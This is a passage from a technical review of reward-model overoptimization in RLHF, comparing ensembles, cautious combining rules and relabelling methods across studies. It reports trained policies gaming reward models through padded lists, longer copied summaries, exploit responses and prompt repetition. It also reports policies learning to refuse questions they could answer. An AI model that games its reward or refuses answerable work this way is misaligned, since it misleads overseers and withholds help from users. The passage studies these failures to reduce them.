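In the running example, varying the budget produces three policies, so the plot has three levels. If r₁ is the gold reward, the levels from least to most cautious are 10, 8.67 and 4, and any caution lowers the reward. If r₃ is the gold reward, they are 0, 2 and 4, and full caution is best. A real plot averages over many prompts and will often rise and then fall as caution increases. If it is still rising at the most cautious setting, the developer needs to test more cautious ones.

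Choosing the highest point on the plot is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose gold reward has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts and the second group has 512 prompts. Each setting's average then has a standard error of 0.09. If ten settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the best-looking one will appear, on average, about 0.14 better than it is. The final test therefore needs different prompts.

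The soft-min temperature and the variance penalty weight also depend on the units of reward. If a developer multiplies every score by 10, the temperature must be 10 times higher, or the weight 10 times lower, to keep the same policy choice. Values from one experiment therefore don't transfer to another reward model until the scales match. CVaR's tail fraction and the percentile ε have no units, so rescaling rewards doesn't affect them. The strength of the KL penalty should stay fixed during the comparison, since weakening it would also change how far the policy can exploit errors.

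Wang and colleagues widen the set automatically. For each prompt they propose the budget

δ = δ₀ + α KL(π, π₀),

where δ₀ comes from a small pilot comparison of proxy and gold scores, and α controls how fast the budget grows. Unlike a KL penalty, this formula doesn't charge the policy for moving away from the starting model.

In the reported runs, they left out δ₀ and set the budget to α times the KL divergence, averaged over the last 20 updates. They tried values of α from 0.5 to 10 and selected 10, the largest, so an even larger value might have been better. At a divergence of 32, near the point where gold reward peaked, this gives a budget of about 320, compared with 40 in the fixed-budget runs. They found that the growing budget worked better than the fixed one. But they used the same gold model to tune the settings and to report the results, which probably makes the method look somewhat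 better than it is.

### Signs of too much and too little caution

Overoptimization is the clearest sign of too little caution, but the developer can often see a problem earlier by checking the margins. If a margin should cover 95% of errors but covers only 80% on the current policy's responses, the set is too small, which is especially worrying when most of the misses are overestimates.

Too much caution usually lowers the gold reward below what ordinary training achieves, and reducing caution raises it again. An overly cautious policy may also stay very close to the starting model, or spread its probability evenly over responses of clearly different quality.

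Another sign is that a larger budget worsens the calculated worst case without changing the policy. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2019) describes this in planning for power grids with uncertain wind. Beyond some point the grid cannot absorb more wind power, so planning for stronger wind raises the calculated cost of wasted power without changing the plan. Jaradat and colleagues found a similar limit in their electricity model. The buyer never imported and exported in the same period, so a budget covering more than half of the uncertain prices had no further effect.

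A policy can have a low gold reward for reasons other than too much caution. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, training on worst-case value reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.27 for the same training method without a correction. They attribute the difference to excessive pessimism. But a useful correction lowers proxy reward to protect gold reward, and this one lowered gold reward more than proxy reward. At the two peaks, the proxy reward was 2.55 with the correction and 2.80 without it, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider with the correction. The correction may have penalized the wrong responses.

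Wang and colleagues may also have chosen the budget badly. They describe a search over settings for the regret method but not for worst-case value. Training on worst-case value with a budget of zero is the same as training without a correction, so a search that included very small budgets should have found a policy with a gold reward close to 1.27 or better.

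## What experiments on language models found

Most of the experiments below follow Gao and colleagues in using a large gold reward model in place of people. The size of the reward models, errors in the labels and the point at which researchers measure the gold reward can affect which rule looks best as much as tuning does.

### Five reward models against one

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on the same ensembles. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

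The experiments used two methods to optimize against the ensembles. These were best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy through many small updates. With best-of-n and the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single reward model. The final gold reward was about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Of the three rules, only the mean led to overoptimization, and only with noisy labels.

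Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the minimum reward across the models or penalizing the variance among their rewards reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward, even in a run of 10,000 steps. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

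The gold model also compared the ensembles' answers with those obtained from single reward models. The table shows how often the ensemble's answer scored higher when the labels were noisy:

| Proxy size and method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
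| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n, most of the gain came simply from combining five models, and the variance penalty added at most 3.6 percentage points. With PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points. It may have mattered more with PPO because PPO can reach responses that the starting model would almost never give. The models' disagreement supports this explanation, since with noisy labels their variance grew about 2.5 times as PPO trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites these experiments as a reason not to treat the mean as the one correct rule.

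Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and ensembles of five did about as well as ensembles of four. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict how prone it was to overoptimization. In one ensemble, optimizing a policy against the member with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, but optimizing against others with lower losses did.

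The sample answers show that these gains did not always extend to accuracy. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on one reward model gave a long answer that kept repeating that the airport is a major hub. The policies trained on the minimum and the variance penalty were less repetitive, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city. The actual distance is about 14 miles, and the repetitive answer had said 10.

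### Several heads on one network

Ahmed and colleagues also used noisy labels, and found that one network with three heads performed as well as three separate reward models. Their policy and proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model had 6.7 billion. When they trained each separate model for only one pass through the comparisons, as they had the shared network, the ensemble of separate models failed to prevent overoptimization.

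They used three members because they read earlier work as showing no benefit from a fourth or fifth. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that a fourth might have improved the full ensemble. Separate heads may also be too similar. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

Yan and colleagues put five heads on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each head gives a mean score and a standard deviation, and the nominal reward is the mean score from the head with the smallest standard deviation. The policy then trains on a mixture:

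w × nominal reward + (1 − w) × lowest reward

One set of experiments measured accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic instead of gold reward. The tests don't measure whether people would prefer the answers. After 200 PPO steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher at w = 0.4 and 1.40% higher at w = 0.6 than with the nominal reward alone. After 800 steps, these advantages had grown to 2.42% and 2.03%, respectively. On some tests, the policy trained on the nominal reward alone became less accurate between steps 200 and 800.

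In a separate comparison, training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest in 12 of 16 tests. Training on the average gave results between the two, and it also tended to reduce accuracy late in training.

Another of their experiments suggests that part of this stability may come from a weaker training signal rather than from detecting errors. They replaced every head's score with a random number, so the scores carried no information about quality. Training on the lowest of the five numbers still did less harm than training on one of them, and a constant reward did the least harm. The lowest of five random numbers varies only about two thirds as much as a single one, so the policy gets a weaker signal and may change less.

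### Caution with a single reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested their maximin method on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The method calculates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. The policy and reward model each had 7 billion parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels for the first experiments. The last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together were slightly larger than the single one, did not rise steadily with the gap, and neither did the disagreement among five.

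They then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the results. The table gives the maximin policy's winning margin, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses:

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one reward model | 11 | 57 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10.5 | 16 |
| Maximin without reference responses | 6 | 57 |
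| Per-response penalty from the same uncertainty | 11.5 | 37 |
| Variance penalty, three 3-billion-parameter models | 12.5 | 57 |
| Variance penalty, five adapters | 46.5 | 68 |

The maximin method also subtracts the score of a reference response, and this step accounted for much of its advantage on summaries. The maximin policy trained without this step and ordinary PPO each lost to the full method by 57 points. Adding reference responses to ordinary PPO cut the margin to 16. The margins of 10.5 and 16 are therefore better estimates of how much caution helped. In theory, subtracting a reference score from a single reward function doesn't change which policy is best, so the step must have helped ordinary PPO by making training smoother.

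Another approach tries to keep the policy among responses that the reward model can judge. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reward model also learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the responses it was fitted to. If the policy chooses a token with zero predicted probability, training treats the choice as leading to the lowest possible reward. All other tokens keep their usual reward. This resembles maximin over a set of reward functions that agree on familiar text and may assign the lowest reward to anything else.

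In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the proxy and the gold model agreed on 75.9% of comparisons involving responses with only supported tokens. For responses with unsupported tokens, they agreed on only 58.1%, not far above chance. Unsupported tokens were therefore a useful sign of unreliable scores, although the proxy still made many errors on supported responses.

Dai and colleagues used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters and proxy models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. With their method, gold reward kept rising at all three proxy sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including four-member ensembles that used the minimum reward across members or a variance penalty. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, in which conservative ensembles slowed the decline in gold reward but did not stop it.

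*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n. It lowers each response's score by an uncertainty estimate that should be small for the model's typical responses and large for unusual ones.

### A benchmark of nine methods

Wang and colleagues compared the regret method with eight alternatives. Their policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and each response was at most 128 tokens. The main proxy had 184 million parameters and agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. They trained the policy with each method for 300 updates, using five random seeds and no KL penalty.

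The main baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, 16 in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows each method's highest gold reward at any point in training, along with the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Rewards are gains over the starting policy:

| Method | Gold | Proxy | KL |
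|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, whole bonus on one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Behavior-supported regularization | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

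InfoRM compresses each response into a short list of numbers and penalizes responses whose numbers fall far from the usual range. The worst-case value method protects against errors in a single learned reward, so its score of 0.79 doesn't measure how well taking the minimum over an ensemble works. Wang and colleagues also tested the ensemble minimum but did not report its score.

Only one of the seven methods for reducing overoptimization beat ordinary GRPO. The other six did worse than both GRPO and PPO. One of those six was the version of the regret method closest to the exact formula, which gives the whole bonus to one response.

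Tuning may account for some of the regret method's lead. Wang and colleagues searched 20 combinations of settings for that method but report only one weight, 1, for the variance penalty. They reran the chosen regret settings with five seeds, which makes a lucky result less likely but doesn't correct for unequal tuning across the methods.

They also repeated the comparison with a worse proxy and a better one. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, overoptimization was stronger and the methods' results differed more. With one that agreed on 95.2%, most methods performed similarly because the proxy had little error left to correct.

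### Why ensembles helped in one study and trailed in the other

Coste and colleagues' ensembles almost always outperformed a single reward model, but both ensembles that Wang and colleagues reported did worse than a single model. The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for the conflicting results is partly conjecture, though some fit the evidence better than others.

The missing KL penalty probably didn't cause the reversal. Wang and colleagues left it out for every method, including GRPO, and Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles beat single reward models without a KL penalty. A small penalty might still have improved the ensembles in the newer benchmark.

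Label noise could explain part of the difference in the size of the gains. Coste and colleagues' gain from best-of-n was much larger with noisy labels, and Wang and colleagues added no noise. Noise also made Coste and colleagues' ensemble members disagree more from the start of PPO training, which gives a cautious rule more information to act on. But their ensembles also gained about 30% with clean labels, so noise cannot explain all of the difference.

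The quality of the ensemble members is a more likely cause. Coste and colleagues compared an ensemble of five reward models with a single model of the same size and training as each member. Wang and colleagues compared one 184-million-parameter model with an ensemble of five models, each less than half its size. The larger model had already been trained on human preferences before they fine-tuned it, while the five smaller ones started as general-purpose language models. Averaging the scores of five weaker reward models can easily give worse results than using one good model.

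Zhang and colleagues compared their per-response penalty with both a single larger reward model and an ensemble of smaller ones, and the ensemble again did worse than the single model. The penalty beat ordinary PPO with one 7-billion-parameter reward model by 6.5 points on dialogue and 20 on summaries, and it beat the ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models by 8.5 and 38.

Wang and colleagues also trained each ensemble member for only one pass through the data, while Coste and colleagues used five. Ahmed and colleagues' full ensemble failed after one pass and worked after three. The model families and datasets differ, so it is uncertain whether more training would have made the newer ensembles work.

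Poor tuning of the variance penalty can explain only part of the gap. The ensemble mean has no variance weight to tune, and it trailed GRPO by even more. Coste and colleagues also found that most reasonable weights worked well. However, Wang and colleagues standardized their scores first, so a weight of 1 isn't equivalent in the two studies.

Finally, the studies measured gold reward at different points in training. Coste and colleagues mostly reported it at the end, when a policy trained against a single reward model may already have overoptimized it. Wang and colleagues reported the peak, which scores every method as if training had stopped at the best moment. An ensemble that mainly keeps gold reward from falling will look better on final reward than on peak reward. Both values matter because, in practice, developers have no gold reward to help them decide when to stop.

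A direct test would use Wang and colleagues' setup with five copies of the 184-million-parameter proxy, trained with different seeds, and report both values. Larger policies also need testing, since none in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues left tests at around 70 billion to future work.

### Averaging several model judges

A developer can also ask existing language models to judge responses, without fitting a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes such an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems. Four language models judged each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to answering "Yes". One judge was the model being trained, and the other three stayed fixed. Each problem has a known answer, so the experiment could track accuracy as well as reward.

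Accuracy improved at first but fell with more training, while the judges' average score kept rising. Using four judges made the reward smoother than using one, but did not prevent overoptimization.

Averaging the log-probabilities was already fairly cautious. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, this average gives the same reward as if all four had given it 31%, while averaging the probabilities gives about 75%. A solution that fooled only one judge would have earned a low reward. The judges probably came to accept many of the same wrong solutions, though the judge that was in training may have contributed. The experiment did not test using the minimum of the judges' scores as the reward.

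### What the methods cost

The methods differ in how much work the reward model needs before and during policy training:

| Method | Training the reward model | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|
| k separate models | k full runs | k passes |
| k heads on one network | One run | One pass |
| k adapters on one network | k smaller runs | k passes |
| Last-layer uncertainty | One run and a matrix inverse | One pass and a matrix calculation |
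| Behavior-supported regularization | One run that also learns to predict tokens | One pass |
| Regret bonus | One run | One pass and a short formula |

Ahmed and colleagues report that their shared network saved time and memory but give no measurements of either.

Yan and colleagues used 24 H800 GPUs during policy training: ten for the policy, ten for a network that predicts future reward, two for the starting model and two for the five-headed reward model. If they had used five separate reward models that needed two GPUs each, the total would have been 32, an increase of a third.

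Dai and colleagues call the extra memory and computation for their method negligible, because the reward model is a language model that can predict tokens. But the proxy in Wang and colleagues' benchmark could not generate text, so Dai and colleagues' method needed an additional 0.5-billion-parameter model there, more than twice the size of the proxy. Wang and colleagues call the overhead of their own regret bonus small, based on the number of extra operations.

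After reinforcement learning, the policy answers without a reward model, so even a large ensemble adds no computation when the policy is used. Best-of-n has to run the ensemble on every request. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours of A100 GPU time to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 0.2 seconds per response. At that rate, a single request with n = 12,500 would take about 42 minutes on one GPU.

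The amount of computation the ensemble adds depends on the size of its reward models. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Five 44-million-parameter reward models therefore add about 16% to the arithmetic needed to generate a response with the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, while five 1.3-billion-parameter models add about 460%. Running time increases by less, because a reward model can process a whole response at once while the policy has to generate it one token at a time.

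## Detecting and reducing errors shared by the whole set

Adding members to an ensemble does not protect against an error they all share. Suppose the running example has a fourth response, D, which scores 9 under all three reward functions but is really worth 0. Its mean, minimum, soft-min and CVaR are all 9, its variance is zero, and its largest regret is 1. If the policy must settle on one response, every rule described so far selects D.

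*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that this problem is general. Write each member's score as true quality plus an error:

rᵢ(x, y) = q(x, y) + eᵢ(x, y)

Adding any amount to q and subtracting it from every eᵢ leaves all the scores unchanged. A combining rule uses only the scores, so it makes the same choice whether D is worth 9 and the scores are correct, or D is worth 0 and every score is 9 too high. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as a person's label, or an assumption about where errors are likely. The correlation sets and the penalty on unsupported tokens rely on such assumptions, so they can discourage unfamiliar behaviour even when every reward model scores it highly.

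### How correlation limits an average

Errors are often only partly shared. If each of k models has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² [ 1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k ].

With σ = 1, ρ = 0.6 and five models, the variance of the average error is 0.68, so averaging cuts the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.82. If the errors were independent, it would fall to 0.45. At this correlation, adding more models can't bring it below 0.77, and five models reduce the variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would.

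In the earlier example with 100 responses of varying quality, one model picked a response 1.77 above average, and five models with independent errors picked one 2.29 above average. If the five models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, they would pick one 1.94 above average, so the gain over a single model would be about a third as large.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimates that four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation could be lower, because the paper measured those errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look the same as errors shared by all four.

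The paper also tested rules for combining judges' scores on 120 grade-school mathematics problems, with five judges and 32 candidate answers per problem. At least one candidate was correct for about 37% of the problems. The mean score picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, the minimum score and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 10.8%, and the best single judge did so for 7.5%. The differences between the rules were well within statistical uncertainty.

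Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the expected reward function a growing ensemble approaches may itself be biased. Two large ensembles trained in the same way would then produce nearly the same policy, with the same flaw. Their agreement would show that the training method gives repeatable results, but not that the reward is correct.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models have in common when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the source.

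The 25 models for each task and size had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on which of many responses was best. Two 3-billion-parameter models choosing from 64 Reddit summaries picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not.

The scores of the chosen summaries also depended on which model scored them. Picking the best of 64 raised the average score by 2.2 points when scored by the model that picked them, by 2.0 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and by 1.7 points when scored by models with different seeds. Checking with a model from the same pretraining run would therefore miss about half of the overestimate that a model from another run reveals.

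Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Reward models (3 billion parameters) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
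| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining seeds, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

On summaries, varying the pretraining seed instead of the fine-tuning seed added 2.7 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst rules for combining the reward models' scores. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only on summaries with the smallest reward models. Hahami and colleagues note that taking the minimum discards every score but the lowest, which can hurt when an ensemble is small or its errors are correlated.

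Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from the starting model, and even the more diverse ensembles sometimes failed. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 when training used a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it used an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds.

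### The failures that survived

Several changes in behaviour appeared with every member of the ensemble and with the ensemble itself:

- **Assistant replies:** About 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the figure was about 50%.
- **Reddit summaries:** Average length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post. Labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than those.
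- **News summaries:** Training for accuracy made the summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Similarly, the policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* settled on patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the four model judges accepted.

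### Judges from different developers

Reward models that differ in more than their random seeds should share fewer errors. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) supports this for image inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture). Individual reward models had their own biases in brightness, composition and colour, and an ensemble of different models gave the best results across benchmarks.

But language models from different developers can share a blind spot. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. To discourage guessing, they made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judges then accepted 13 to 45% of correct answers about the capitals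 of former states, such as Yugoslavia, compared with 54 to 92% for present-day states.

A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. The 750 training questions included twelve about former states that the untrained model answered correctly, but the panel rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. In the runs with individual judges, the models still knew most of the capitals they refused to name, since they named at least 90% of them correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

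The judges all underrated good answers, and requiring all five to accept an answer would have rejected even more good ones. Yue and Vance found that they could do without judges for this task. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded an answer if it appeared in at least 20 of the samples. Training this way earned nearly the same true reward as training with an answer key, and the models refused to answer for only about a tenth of the former capitals they had known. The method needs short answers that can be matched with one another, and a labelled sample to check the threshold of 20.

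### Checking with an outside evaluator

An evaluator trained on the same preference data as an ensemble can share the ensemble's errors and so miss them. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 evaluator was trained on the same data, so they also used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on it, to compare responses. Both evaluators rated the ensembles above single reward models. However, the PaLM-2 comparisons showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting model.

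Giving the evaluator information that the reward model lacks also helps. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge sees a reference answer and labels responses that exploit the reward, for example by refusing a harmless request. The paper then considers only cases where the training reward is higher for the trained policy's response than for the response from the model before reinforcement learning. If many of those higher-scoring responses are exploits, the reward function itself is favouring them.

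Outside evaluators make mistakes too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared two evaluators from different model families. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key to check the rankings against.

Using two evaluators can separate their mistakes from the panel's. Let q₁ and q₂ be their estimates of quality, and let e be the error of the panel's mean score r̄. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent of each other and of the panel's, then

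Cov(r̄ − q₁, r̄ − q₂) = Var(e).

With only one evaluator, the right-hand side would also include the variance of that evaluator's own mistakes. But the method needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the bound on the panel's error was too loose to be useful, and a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs by the paper's estimate. Independence is also hard to establish when both evaluators are language models.

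### Tracking length, format and disagreement

Simple measurements can catch some shared errors without a second evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the typical outputs of reward hacking as repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style. A developer can therefore measure length, lists, repetition and copying during training and compare the results with the same measurements of the preferred responses in the data. This would have made the jump from 8% to 50% in list-formatted replies obvious.

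A change in the format of a model's answers does not prove that something is wrong. After training with one of Yue and Vance's judges, a model began writing complete sentences and doubled the length of its answers, but it also corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes. People should read a sample of the answers before deciding whether the change is harmful.

Averages can also hide a serious failure. Models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for equally abstaining models trained with random rejections. Only a breakdown by type of question showed that one group had lost most of its answers in one category. Yue and Vance recommend checking for this before training by having the judge score answers that are probably right and counting the rejections for each type of question.

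Disagreement among the members is easy to monitor but has a blind spot. With equal error variances and a common zero, the average variance of the scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. For five models with σ = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Variance among scores | Variance of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two variances always add up to 1, so the models disagree least when their average is least reliable.

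High disagreement is still a useful warning. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that a measure of disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold reward on the starting model's responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on responses designed to make the reward models disagree (−0.70). A sharp rise in disagreement is a good reason to inspect the policy's responses, but low disagreement is not evidence that they are good.

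### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

Instead of waiting for training to find a flaw, a developer can search for one. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to attack a target reward model R₁, using a second model R₂ for comparison. The attacking policy's reward is

- R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) is above the average for the starting model's responses to that prompt,
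- R₁(x, y) − 25 otherwise.

Setting λ between 8 and 12 steers the attacking policy toward responses that R₂ scores very low but the target still scores above average. Bukharin and colleagues keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, and pair each with an ordinary response of above-average score, which they label as preferred. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

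They tested the attack on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, respectively. For a policy simply trained too long against the same reward model, the figures were between 18 and 24%. The first model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. A check on length alone would probably miss the last two flaws.

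Retraining made the reward models harder to exploit. In tests on real preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a simulated test, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The whole procedure took 672 A100 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

Adv-RM misses any response that both models overrate. If R₂ is another member of the same ensemble, the search will mostly find flaws specific to one model. An R₂ with a different origin is more likely to expose errors that the whole ensemble shares, because it may score the affected responses low. The automatic labels can also be wrong. Annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two larger models, so people should check a sample of the attacks before the developer retrains on them.

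### Labelling the trained policy's responses

New human labels can correct an error that every reward model shares if they cover the responses where it occurs. Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, though most methods gained little after the third round.

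The choices of training labels and starting policy mattered most. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each policy from the original model was safer than continuing from the previous policy, because overoptimized policies rarely recovered. With the smallest reward models, averaging the rewards or weights of models from different rounds did no better than using the newest model alone. These ensembles were more competitive when the reward models were larger.

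A developer can also keep collecting labels as the policy trains. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an algorithm that draws 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy, has a simulated labeller compare two of them, and keeps updating both the reward model and the policy. Earlier algorithms of this type improved for a while and then collapsed, so fresh labels alone do not guarantee stable training.

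Which responses to label matters as much as how many, since the starting model may almost never give the ones that cause problems. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose first training a trial policy against the current reward. They then label a sample of its responses, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and correct the reward before the real training run. The weights come from a set of reward functions around the current one. Each response's chance of being labelled is proportional to the highest probability it could have under a policy trained on any function in the set. They call this method envelope sampling.

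Their theory includes a simple case with one good response and many bad ones that the reward function overrates. Suppose there are 1,000 bad responses and the starting model gives one of them 0.1% of the time. Labeling 20,000 of its responses would correct about 20 bad ones and leave about 980 uncorrected. If the trial policy has trained hard enough against the faulty reward, envelope sampling with the same number of labels has at least a 95% chance of covering all 1,000. Each label in this example corrects only the response it is attached to. A real reward model can generalize from a few examples, so both methods should need fewer labels in practice.

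In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a controlled test of flattery, reward hacking persisted when the reward was corrected with the starting model's responses, but decreased when it was corrected with envelope samples. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the current one, an assumption that a developer usually cannot verify.

Relabelling also depends on correct labels. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the answer key rejected 37 to 39% of the answers that a more careful check accepted. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with that key refused to answer 70% of new questions and had a lower true reward than before training.
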